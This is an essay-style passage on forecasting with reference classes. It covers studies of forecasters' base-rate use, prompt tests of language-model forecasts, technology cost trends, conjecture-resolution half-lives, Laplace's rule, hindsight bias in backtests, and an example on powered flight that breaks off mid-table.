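Karvetski and colleagues measured forecasters' use of comparison classes from the reasons they wrote at the time, to avoid relying on memory. One question asked whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range in the summer of 2019. A forecaster who writes that the last such launch was in 2017 is using past cases, unlike one who writes that Kim seeks attention when he feels ignored.

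They took pairs of reasons from 100 questions, one with a comparison class and one without, and trained a statistical model to tell them apart by their words. Typical clues were "last", "past", "year" and "average". The model then estimated the probability that each reason contained a comparison class, and they averaged these probabilities for each forecaster.

| | 2019 tournament | Good Judgment Project |
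|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 485 online workers | 1,948 (counted once per year) |
| Forecasts with reasons | 27,507 | 69,263 |
| Correlation of comparison classes with accuracy | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Share of variation in accuracy | 3% | 10% |

The last row is the square of the correlation. People who wrote about past cases were more accurate in both data sets, but other factors accounted for most of the difference between good and bad forecasters. In the 2019 tournament, a measure of how far people grappled with competing arguments had a slightly higher correlation with accuracy, 0.20. The length of people's reasons had a correlation of only 0.12 with accuracy, but more than 0.70 with the comparison-class score. Someone who puts more effort into a question will probably write more, mention more past cases and forecast better, even if considering past cases does nothing to improve the forecast.

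In the fourth year of the project, people also ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. This self-report correlated with accuracy at 0.15, compared with 0.33 for the text measure, and the two measures correlated with each other at only 0.29. This is a good reason to doubt the self-reports in the 2016 study. The text measure could also be wrong, since it is based on words about time and numbers, which may partly reflect careful research in general.

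The randomised part of the data suggests that training only slightly increased the use of comparison classes. The regression coefficients imply that a typical 32-word reason from an untrained forecaster had about a 20% chance of containing a comparison class. Training raised this to about 24%, partly by making the reasons longer. With so small a change, comparison classes could explain most of the gain in accuracy only if using them helped enormously. It seems more likely that the other lessons in the course also helped.

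All of this concerns only whether forecasters used past cases. A forecaster who relies on one poor reference class gets the same score on the text measure as a forecaster who carefully compares three good ones.

### Asking a language model for a base rate

Researchers can change the instruction they give a language model while keeping the model and the question the same. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 instructions on 100 yes-or-no questions with four models from 2024 in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. One instruction was only a request for a probability, and the other 37 added something to that request.

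With the "base rate first" instruction, the model had to start from how often similar events had happened and adjust that frequency for the details of the case. With another, it had to estimate in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur, much as the novices were asked to do. The table shows how these two instructions and two others changed the Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements, and an asterisk marks a change that was still significant after correction for the number of instructions tested.

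| Instruction | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Multiple reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

The models' average scores were between about 0.21 and 0.23, so an improvement of 0.011 is roughly 5%. Its statistical significance depends on the analysis. The simpler analysis treats about 390 forecasts per instruction as independent, although they are four models' answers to the same 100 questions. If the instruction changed all four models' forecasts in the same way on each question, the standard error would double, and the gain from "base rate first" would no longer be significant.

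The main analysis allows for these shared questions. On its own, the result for "base rate first" would be just significant, with a p-value of about 0.04, but among 37 instructions a few such results are likely by chance. (The paper lists an uncorrected p-value of 0.25 and a corrected one of 0.77. A single correction gives 0.25, so the published figures seem to apply it twice. The conclusion is the same.)

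Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the more successful instructions and added two models trained to reason at length. Combining "base rate first" with an instruction to think step by step gave no improvement, and combining it with the question about 100 similar cases gave an improvement of 0.004. None of the combinations was significantly better than asking for a probability alone. Base rates may still help slightly, but 100 questions are too few to distinguish a small benefit from zero. The models may also consider base rates without being told to, in which case the instruction would add little.

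"Multiple reference classes" comes closest to the problem of weights, and its gain was even smaller. The researchers scored only the final probability, so a model that found poor classes could get the same score as one that found good classes but weighted them badly.

### Comparing models with one overall base rate

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) used far more questions, a sample of 3,000 from the prediction market Polymarket. They gave six models only the text of each question, with no search results or market prices. They compared the forecasts with a constant equal to the share of all questions in the same period that resolved yes.

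A constant base-rate forecast had a Brier score of 0.216 on about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude did slightly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. Two smaller Qwen models scored 0.210 and 0.234.

One Claude model's training data ended after about two-fifths of these questions had resolved, so the data might have included some answers. Opus 4.1 provides better evidence because its training data ended in March 2025. It had the best score of the six models, 0.183, so answers in the training data do not seem to explain the Claude models' advantage.

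The constant also had a small advantage, because Li and colleagues calculated it from the outcomes of the questions they were scoring. If yes was the less common answer in both periods, the published figures imply that about 37% of the earlier questions and 32% of the later ones resolved yes. Using the earlier rate would have worsened the constant's score by only about 0.003.

More importantly, the constant is a very crude outside view, because it puts earthquakes, football matches and ceasefires in one reference class. Suppose half the questions belonged to categories in which 20% resolved yes, and half to categories in which 44% did. The overall rate would still be 32%, but a forecaster who used each category's rate would score about 0.203 instead of 0.216–0.218. That would remove much of the Claude models' advantage without any knowledge of the individual questions. Li and colleagues sorted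 the questions into nine categories, so they could have used category base rates as a baseline, but they did not.

The scores by category are too imprecise to support many conclusions about conflicts, because only 34 of the later questions concerned geopolitics. On these, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, and the smallest Qwen model scored 0.149. A newer version could be worse at geopolitics, but even a difference this large on 34 questions is not enough evidence for choosing a model, let alone a set of weights.

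### What a test of class weights would need

None of these studies compares different weights for several stated reference classes on the same questions. Green and Armstrong compared weights, but for individual past cases that each expert chose. Later work on the Good Judgment Project also uses weights. For example, Martin (2026), *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, counts the most accurate forecasters up to ten times as much as the least accurate, but these weights apply to people, who may have used any reference class or none.

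The tournaments probably had enough questions for a rough test. In the earlier example of three classes with base rates of 10%, 30% and 60%, one set of weights gives 21% and equal weights give 33%. If 21% is exactly right, about 340 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Brier scores at the usual significance level. The Good Judgment Project data used by Karvetski and colleagues cover 481 questions, though some of them surely depend on the same events. If the two forecasts were half as far apart, the test would need four times as many questions.

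The data don't record forecasters' reference classes. Forecasters wrote a few dozen words about each question and typically mentioned the past only in a single remark, such as the date of the last missile launch. A future tournament could ask them to name two or three reference classes, with a base rate for each, before they give a probability. Researchers could then apply different weights to the same base rates and test whether the forecasters' own probabilities were more accurate than a plain average of those rates.

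## Technology costs and mathematical conjectures

Researchers have collected decades of yearly costs for products such as solar panels, transistors and beer. They can apply a forecasting rule to the early years and score it on the later ones, without relying on forecasters to report which past cases they had in mind. Each technology also belongs to a reference class of other technologies, so the same data can help a forecaster decide how much to trust a technology's own record.

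### Six formulas for falling costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on 62 technologies. Each technology had 10 to 39 years of data on production and inflation-adjusted cost per unit.

| Formula | What the cost depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's law | Total production so far | Best overall |
| Wright's law, lagged | The same, one year earlier | Close to Wright's law |
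| Moore's law | Time alone | Close, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | Production in the current year | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Total and current production | Worse at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and total production | Large, erratic errors |

Costs fall by a fixed percentage each year under Moore's law, and by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles under Wright's law.

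The researchers backtested each formula by starting from each past year in turn and forecasting the cost in every later year on record. They scored a forecast by the logarithm of its ratio to the actual cost, so predicting twice the actual cost scored as badly as predicting half of it.

Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Fitting it requires separating the effect of time from the effect of production, which is hard because production usually grows over time. Weights are hard to estimate for the same reason when the forecasts' errors are correlated.

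The remaining five formulas gave similar results. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas, so a forecaster gains more from knowing how predictable a technology is than from choosing the best formula. Errors also grew quickly with time. Moore's law, applied to data ending in 2009, gave a forecast of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity from home solar systems in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. The forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

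### Why time and production forecast equally well

Wright's law implies Moore's law if production grows at a steady rate. Let $r$ be the yearly rise in the logarithm of total production and $\omega$ the fall in the logarithm of cost for each unit of that rise. The logarithm of cost then falls by $\omega r$ a year. For solar panels, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated $r$ at 0.318 and $\omega$ at 0.380. The product, 0.121, equals the average yearly fall they measured directly.

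They compared the two laws on 51 technologies. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it the true future production, and its advantage was mostly at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts. Using true future production is leakage if the aim is to imitate a real forecast, but it is reasonable for asking what would happen to costs under a given production plan.

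A forecaster would learn very little from these tests about how to weight the two laws, because the laws make nearly the same errors and almost any weights give the same accuracy. The weights start to matter when production stops growing at a steady rate, but Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of that to tell which law forecasts better.

Moore's law and Wright's law tied in the backtest, but their forecasts for solar costs should diverge as solar's growth slows. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) estimate that solar and wind would supply all useful energy by about 2036 at current growth rates, so growth must slow before then. They expect solar electricity to cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 if costs keep following Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law and plausible deployment plans.

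### How wrong a forecast is likely to be

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond used only Moore's law and focused on the size of its forecast errors. Most of their records were 15 or 20 years long, too short to show how often a ten-year forecast for one technology goes badly wrong, so they pooled the errors of 53 technologies.

1. Take six consecutive yearly costs for one technology, which give five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost.
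2. Average the five changes and extend that trend from the latest cost.
3. Record the error at every later year for which the actual cost is known.
4. Divide each error by the technology's usual yearly fluctuation and by a factor that grows with the length of the forecast.
5. Move forward a year and repeat, then pool the rescaled errors from all technologies.

The fourth step makes an error for transistors comparable with one for milk. If $K$ is the standard deviation of a technology's yearly changes, $m$ the number of changes used to estimate the trend and $\tau$ the number of years ahead, the expected squared error is

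$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in the estimated trend. For a ten-year forecast based on five changes, the terms are 10 and 20, so two-thirds of the expected squared error comes from having so little data on the trend. With 16 changes, the second term falls to about 6. Farmer and Lafond found that longer records reduced errors roughly as the formula predicts.

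But the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The formula assumes that shocks are independent from year to year, whereas in the data a bad year tends to be followed by another. The researchers added a single number for this persistence, the same for every technology, and chose the value that best matched the observed errors (0.63). The adjusted formula then fitted well at all horizons from one to 20 years, partly because they had chosen the number to fit the errors. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only about 0.25, which they rejected as too low to explain the errors.

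### A technology's own record and its class

This method estimates the persistence of shocks entirely from the class of 53 technologies, but the class does not affect the central forecast for any one of them. A solar panel's trend and usual fluctuation come entirely from past solar prices.

The choice of reference class still changes the forecast a great deal. Solar panels cost 82 cents a watt in 2013 and had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year. Extending that trend gives roughly 15 cents in 2030. The formula gives a 1.3% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 if it uses only the solar record and assumes independent shocks, and a 5% chance if it uses the persistence of shocks estimated from all the technologies.

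The same forecast gives about 30 cents for 2023, in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer put panel costs that year at about 26 cents in 2020 dollars, which are worth somewhat less than 2013 dollars. The outcome was a little below the central forecast and well inside the range. The forecast succeeded on data that did not exist when it was made, but this result covers only one technology.

The weights need not be all or nothing. Nagy and colleagues estimated how fast errors grow for each technology by treating it as a random draw from the whole class. This method pulls unusual technologies toward the class average, especially when their records are short or noisy. Neither study did the same for the trend in costs, though the arithmetic is simple. If true trends vary between technologies with standard deviation $s$, the best weight on a technology's own estimated trend is

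$$\lambda = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + K^2/m},$$

and the class average gets the rest. Suppose $s$ is 0.05. Solar panels have a $K$ of 0.15, so five yearly changes earn their own trend a weight of only 36%, while 33 changes earn it 79%. If panels had not become any cheaper over the past five years, and the class average was a fall of 7% a year, the combined forecast would be a fall of about 4.5% a year. A backtest on the same data could show whether this improves on using the technology's own trend alone.

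The best weight can also change with the forecast horizon. Baumgärtner and Farmer studied solar costs in 65 countries and wind costs in 68, and found that costs other than the panel or turbine, such as installation and permits, drift toward the world average over about five to seven years. If a country's gap from that average shrinks exponentially with a timescale of six years, a forecaster should keep 85% of the gap for next year, 43% for five years ahead and 19% for ten. They use each country's own average for solar panel output, because sunshine does not converge in this way.

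### Milk, chemicals and the technologies left out

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, but the number is misleading because longer records provide many more starting dates. The longest, for milk in the United States, accounts for 1,270 of the forecasts, or about a fifth. They found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much. Many of the other records are for chemicals and come from a book published in 1972.

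A more serious problem is that the researchers selected technologies using their full cost records. They began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant fall in cost, including crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 13% a year. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies would fail this test. Someone who had seen nuclear costs fall for a few years might have extended that trend and been badly wrong, and the pooled errors exclude such mistakes.

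The results also held up when the analysis was repeated on random halves of the 53 technologies, but those halves still excluded the 13 missing technologies. The reported errors therefore apply to technologies already known to be improving, and someone forecasting a new technology should probably allow for larger errors.

### Experts against trends

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models based on past trends forecast costs better than experts do. It compared forecasts for six energy technologies, made at various past dates, with actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from interviews and surveys of experts, and the rest came from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law.

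The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely than the experts' to contain the actual cost, and the models' central forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from a research institute involved in the study. The experts' ranges were too narrow, a common fault that a record of past errors is well suited to correcting.

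Both approaches gave central forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies. This is only weak evidence that forecasters should expect faster progress than the trend. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the technologies were independent, at least five of six would be too high 11% of the time. All six were energy technologies scored in the same year, so they were not independent, which makes such a result more likely to occur by chance. Meng and her co-authors warn against applying the results to most other cases.

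In Farmer and Lafond's larger class of 53 technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond about 11 years. A forecaster who relies on recent energy technologies would lower a trend forecast of costs, while one who relies on the 53 technologies would raise it or leave it alone.

Expert forecasts and long-term trends can both miss a sudden change in costs, and wind power is an example. According to a technical brief from Berkeley Lab, experts surveyed in 2015 overestimated costs in 2019 and 2020, and gave less than a 10% chance to costs as low as the actual ones. Over the previous five years, the cost of onshore wind power had fallen by 35–46% for each doubling of production, two to four times the long-term rate. A forecast based on the long-term trend would also have missed most of this fall.

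A new technology has no cost trend to extend, so a forecaster must use the trend of similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and co-authors, who asked experts to rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customised for each site, then applied the rates of cost decline found among technologies of that type. When the method was checked against past costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83–100% of the projected range overlapped with actual costs. This is a sensible way to choose a reference class, because experts judge a design more reliably than they predict its price. But wide ranges overlap easily with actual costs, and anyone rating solar panels in 2024 already knew how cheap they had become, which may have influenced the ratings.

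### Why dates of arrival are harder to test

Farmer and Lafond's method produces 105 forecasts from a 20-year cost record. A technology's arrival provides only one date, and people often disagree about it because early versions barely work. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* found that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* had made poor forecasts of breakthrough technologies, but the share of technologies that arrive within 20 years cannot be calculated from one magazine's record.

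To calculate that share, a forecaster needs a list of technologies people were trying to develop at the start of the period, including those that never arrived. Histories of technology mostly cover what worked. If two of ten projects succeeded, but a history includes only those two and one famous failure, the success rate appears to be 67% instead of 20%.

Mathematical conjectures are much easier to study. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved. Most have a known date, and unsolved ones can remain famous for centuries.

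### The half-life of a remembered conjecture

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes such a data set from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the years when mathematicians proposed and resolved them. It updated their status in 2020.

AI Impacts accounted for unsolved conjectures with the Kaplan–Meier method, a standard technique for records that include unfinished cases. Such a record might include three conjectures solved after 10, 40 and 80 years and three still open after 20, 60 and 100 years.

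- All six reached year 10, when one was solved, so 5/6 remained unsolved.
- Four had records reaching year 40, when one was solved. The unsolved share falls to 5/6 × 3/4, or 63%.
- Two had records reaching year 80, when one was solved, which halves the share to 31%.

A conjecture that has been open for 20 years counts in the first step but not in later ones, because its status at year 40 is still unknown.

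The AI Impacts curve closely followed an exponential decline with a half-life of 117 years, which Bergal rounds to about 100. A half-life of 100 years means an unsolved conjecture has a 0.7% chance of being solved each year, whatever its age, compared with 0.6% for a half-life of 117 years. The fit left out the final point, at 750 years, because no conjectures remained unsolved there and the spreadsheet could not take the logarithm of zero.

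The data include only conjectures that people remember, which can bias the estimated half-life in either direction. Suppose mathematicians proposed 100 conjectures a century ago, and half have been solved. If people remember all the solved ones but only half of the open ones, the list has 50 solved and 25 open, and the half-life appears to be 63 years. If people instead remember all the open ones but forget half of the solved ones, perhaps because they turned out to be easy, the half-life appears to be 171 years. Bergal mentions both biases, but the data don't show which is stronger.

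Conjectures also take time to become famous. One that is solved within a month of being posed is unlikely ever to appear on Wikipedia, so the early years of the curve are missing many quick solutions.

The six years between the two versions of the list allow a cleaner test. A researcher could count how many of the conjectures open in 2014 were solved by 2020. A conjecture's fame in 2014 could not have depended on a later solution. With a half-life of 117 years, about 3.5 of every 100 open conjectures should have been solved in that time, so the list would need to be long for the result to be informative.

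### Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster can also ignore other conjectures and use only how long this one has stayed open. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success on the next trial, after $S$ successes in $T$ trials, as

$$\frac{S+1}{T+2}.$$

The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first trial. For a conjecture open for 20 years, with each year as a trial, it gives 1/22, or 4.5%. The half-life gives 0.7%, and the equal-weights average is 2.6%.

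Under Laplace's rule, a conjecture that has been open for 20 years has a 50% chance of being solved within the next 21. Under the half-life, it takes 100 years to reach the same chance. Laplace's rule also gives a new conjecture a 50% chance of being solved in its first year, which is far too high for any problem known to be difficult.

The answer also depends on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of a region with no earthquakes in ten years. Counting that decade as one trial gives a 67% chance of no earthquake in the next decade, while counting the same decade as ten yearly trials gives 52%.

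They recommend a version without trials. If nothing has happened in a period of length $T$, the chance that nothing happens for a further period $t$ is

$$\left(1 + \frac{t}{T}\right)^{-1}.$$

For a conjecture open for 20 years, the new version gives a 4.8% chance of a solution in the next year, close to the original 4.5%. The choice of time unit matters more for a conjecture open for one year, where Laplace's rule gives 33% with yearly trials and 48% with monthly ones. The new version doesn't depend on the unit, but the 50% it gives is still too optimistic. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule will do badly when success probably takes a long time and the record is short, as is usually the case with a young conjecture.

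One remedy is to base the starting chance on the record of other conjectures. If the chance of a solution in the first year is $1/M$, an adjusted version of Laplace's rule gives a chance of $1/(M+N)$ for the next year after $N$ years without a solution. In Laplace's original rule, $M$ is 2. A starting chance of 0.7% gives an $M$ of about 145. The table compares the chance of a solution in the next year under each rule.

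| Years open | Half-life of 100 years | Laplace's rule | Equal weights | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 14.3% | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 0.7% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 300 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

For a conjecture that has been open for 20 years, the adjusted rule gives less than a quarter of the equal-weights figure, although both use the same two sources of evidence. Equal weighting gives Laplace's assumption about the first year as much weight as centuries of mathematics. The adjusted rule replaces that assumption and counts the conjecture's own 20 years as a small addition to the record of the class. The adjusted rule seems better here, though it depends on a half-life that memory distorts.

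### A test with the predictions fixed in advance

In January 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a test of Laplace's rule on 206 conjectures. He fixed the predictions before anyone knew which conjectures would be solved, so the solutions could not influence the list or the rule, as they can in any backtest on remembered conjectures.

The test's usefulness depends on the ages of the conjectures. If all 206 had been open for 20 years, Laplace's rule would predict about 26 solutions in three years, and a half-life of 100 years would predict about four, so even a rough count would show which was closer. If all had been open for 100 years, the predictions would be about six and four, and chance could easily make the less accurate method look better. For conjectures open for about 143 years, the two methods give the same yearly chance of a solution. Anyone scoring such a list should therefore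 report young and old conjectures separately, because an accurate total could combine far too many predicted solutions among the young with too few among the old.

One objection to this test is that solutions are correlated. A new technique may settle several related conjectures within a few years, and a proof of one sometimes implies another. If every pair of outcomes had a correlation of 0.01, the effective number of questions would fall from 206 to about 68, and at 0.05 it would fall to about 18. A burst of solutions could then make Laplace's rule look good for reasons unrelated to how long each conjecture had been open.

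### When AI systems help with the proofs

AI systems have begun to write proofs for open problems, which makes the old base rate harder to use. The half-life describes conjectures that humans worked on over centuries, while the number of mathematicians grew enormously. The AI Impacts curve sorts conjectures by age, not calendar date, so it doesn't show whether the yearly chance of a solution rose as the field grew.

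The difficulty resembles the choice between Moore's law and Wright's law. A half-life is measured in years, but progress may depend more on the amount of work. Suppose mathematicians have spent 40 person-years on a conjecture over 20 years, and next year AI systems do the equivalent of another 40. The rule from Sevilla and Erdil gives a 4.8% chance of a solution next year if applied to calendar time, and 50% if applied to work. The 50% figure is too high if the systems mostly repeat approaches that have already failed, but the 4.8% figure doesn't account for the extra work. Forecasters could avoid this choice while effort grew slowly, because the two measures gave similar forecasts.

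Counting the results requires care too. A large number of machine-written proofs says little about remembered conjectures, since many may concern problems that nobody had put on a list. The useful figure is the share of a list fixed beforehand that has been settled, and a claimed proof should count only after mathematicians or a proof-checking program have confirmed it. (With a program, someone must also confirm that the statement it checked is really the conjecture.)

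Suppose a list has 200 open conjectures, so the old rate predicts 1.4 solutions a year. In one year, AI systems produce proofs of six, and mathematicians have confirmed two of the proofs. Two or more solutions would occur in about 41% of years at the old rate, so there would be no reason to change it. Six or more would occur in only about 0.3% of years. Whether to abandon the old rate would depend almost entirely on the four unconfirmed proofs.

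If the others held up, the forecaster would need a new rate and have only one year of data to estimate it. Six solutions among 200 is 3%, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points even if the outcomes were independent. The first conjectures solved would probably be those best suited to the new methods, so the same rate might not continue. A forecaster could mix the new rate with the old one, but could not determine how much weight to give each from the record before AI systems wrote proofs.

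## How hindsight enters when people build the test

In most backtests, unlike Sempere's test on conjectures, the people who choose the questions, list the reference classes and rate the similarities already know how the cases turned out. Restricting the data to what existed on the forecast date doesn't remove this leakage, because it comes from the researchers' memories.

Some schemes leave more room for a researcher's judgement than others, and hindsight can make those schemes win comparisons they should lose. Hindsight would matter little for choosing weights if it improved every scheme's score equally.

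### Questions, cases and revised data

In the earlier example, three reference classes have base rates of 10%, 30% and 60%, and one set of unequal weights gives a forecast of 21% while equal weights give 33%. Suppose 100 such questions came up and the event happened in 20 of them. The unequal weights do better, with an average Brier score of 0.160 against 0.178. But if the person building the test remembers all 20 events and only 40 of the 80 occasions when nothing happened, the event occurs in a third of the questions on the list. Equal weights then do better, with 0.222 against 0.237, although neither forecast has changed.

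Forgetting the failures favours whichever scheme gives higher forecasts. This is probably the usual direction of error for inventions and wars, since a crisis that fades away leaves less of a trace than one that ends in fighting. Memory can also err in the other direction, as it did with the conjectures.

The researcher then has to decide which borderline cases belong in each class. One extra success raises the base rate from 25% to 40% in a class with one success among four cases, but only from 25% to 27% in a class with ten among forty. If the event happened and the researcher leans toward admitting successes, the schemes that rely on narrow classes gain the most. (Firms that drop out of a database distort a class too, without anyone deciding to exclude them.)

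Backtests that use revised data also tend to favour narrow classes. In December 2008 the committee that dates US recessions announced that one had begun in December 2007. A backtest with a forecast date of June 2008 can easily class that month as a recession month, though a forecaster at the time could not have been sure it was one. The mistake helps a scheme that gives most weight to periods with the same economic conditions, but barely helps one that relies on the record of all months.

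### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. He randomly assigned students to five groups. Everyone read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. For four of the groups, the passage ended with a sentence reporting one of those outcomes as the true one.

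The table shows the average probabilities for the Gurkha war, from groups of about 20 people.

| Reported outcome | British victory | Gurkha victory | Stalemate, no peace | Stalemate, then peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 21% | 32% | 12% |
| British victory | 57% | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| Gurkha victory | 30% | 38% | 20% | 11% |
| Stalemate, no peace | 26% | 17% | 48% | 10% |
| Stalemate, then peace | 33% | 16% | 24% | 27% |

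The British won, so three of the four reports were false, but each report made the outcome it described seem more likely. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, covering two historical events and two psychotherapy cases. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

He also asked the students to rate the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read no outcome rated its relevance at 4.3, compared with 5.8 for those who read that the British had won and 4.1 for those who read that the Gurkhas had won.

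In another experiment, students read a reported outcome but had to answer as they would have without knowing it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points on average, not significantly less than in the earlier experiment. The gain was 8.7 points when students guessed the answers of other people who didn't know the outcome, which is almost exactly what a researcher does when imagining a forecaster in the past.

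A backtest tests what a forecaster could have said in the past, so even a sensible lesson from the outcome is leakage. Someone who hears that the Gurkhas won could reasonably expect mountain fighters to do better in the next war, but that lesson wasn't available to anyone forecasting the Gurkhas' own war. Roese and Vohs (2012) explain in *Hindsight Bias* that knowing an outcome helps with present and future decisions but causes errors in judging past ones.

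### Similarity ratings made after the event

To rate how closely an earlier war resembles the Gurkha war, a person has to decide which facts matter. Fischhoff's students judged this differently after they had read an outcome. He did not test similarity ratings, but they probably shift in the same way. Any such shift favours similarity weights over equal weights, since equal weights use no ratings.

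Even a small shift can decide a comparison. Suppose the event happens on a third of the questions in the earlier example, and a rater who knows nothing useful would weight the three classes equally. Knowing the outcomes, the rater moves a tenth of the weight from the 10% class to the 60% class when the event happened, and the same amount the other way when it didn't. The forecasts become 38% and 28% instead of 33%, a shift of five points, which is less than half the average shift in Fischhoff's first experiment. The average Brier score still falls from 0.222 to 0.180. That is a gain of 0.042 from ratings that contain no information about similarity, while the unequal weights in the earlier example gained only 0.015 when they were exactly right.

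### Whether warnings help

*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) found a similar effect of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's record, in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations when people had to ignore the outcome. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of 0.12. The bias seems real on average, but its size depends on the people and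 the task, so subtracting 10.8 points from a rating would not reliably correct it.

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. *I knew it all along* describes a 1977 study in which the bias persisted among people who had heard about it and been told to avoid it. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might help.

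Roese and Vohs recommend having people explain how other outcomes could have happened. In one study they describe, physicians who knew the correct diagnosis gave a reason for each competing diagnosis, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Roese and Vohs advise considering no more than two or three alternatives, because someone who struggles to think of a fourth may take the difficulty as a sign that the known outcome was inevitable.

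They call this strategy consistently effective, but Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce the bias did not, as a group, have smaller effects. Many of those studies used other techniques, so both findings can be right. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) also found that judgements can improve somewhat, as people lowered their probabilities when asked for a foresight judgement after a hindsight one.

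Partly reducing the effect of hindsight isn't enough for a backtest, though. If the rater in the example above moved the forecasts by 2.5 points instead of 5, the false gain would still be 0.022, more than the true gain of 0.015.

### Powered flight as seen from 1900

A forecaster at the start of 1900 might want to know whether a person will fly in a powered, heavier-than-air machine within ten years. The answer came on 17 December 1903. In a telegram reproduced in *The Achievement of Flight*, Orville Wright reported four flights that day, the longest lasting 57 seconds.

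People at the time compared flight with very different things. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb compared it with squaring the circle, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube, which mathematicians had attempted for thousands of years before proving them impossible. He also considered the nineteenth century's successes, including the steamship, railway, telegraph and telephone, but rejected them as a guide. He argued that someone asked in 1800 to imagine the future would have thought of the flying machine but none of those four. Although Newcomb was wrong about flight, he was right to reject this class, because it includes only successes and so has a 100% success rate by construction.

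The flight attempts themselves are another reference class. The engineer Octave Chanute reviewed virtually every flight experiment up to that time in *Progress in Flying Machines*, and his conclusion mentions the "many failures" he had described. No person had yet flown as the question requires, but a rate of zero would be too low because it would have ruled out success forever. The inventor George Cayley published his main papers on flight around 1810. If the count starts there, the rule from Sevilla and Erdil gives a 10% chance of success in the ten years after the first 90 without it.

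Enthusiasts looked at what already worked. Chanute described 18 flying machines of increasing size by the Australian inventor Lawrence Hargrave, all of which flew, though none carried a person. Samuel Langley, who had flown steam-powered models, claimed in an article reprinted by Library of America (2013) to have demonstrated that mechanical flight was practicable. In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright pointed out that Otto Lilienthal had used gliders to show that a person could practise in the air. These examples suggest a reference class of inventions that worked as models or in part but not yet at full scale. Nobody had counted how often such inventions succeeded within ten years, so the 40% in the table is a guess.

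The weights in the table are also invented. One column shows the weights a sceptic like Newcomb might have given, and the other shows those a modern rater who knows what happened in 1903 might give.

| Reference class | Base rate | Sceptic's weight | Modern rater's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems sought for thousands of years | 0% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Earlier attempts at flight | 10% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
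| Inventions that worked as models or in part | 40% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
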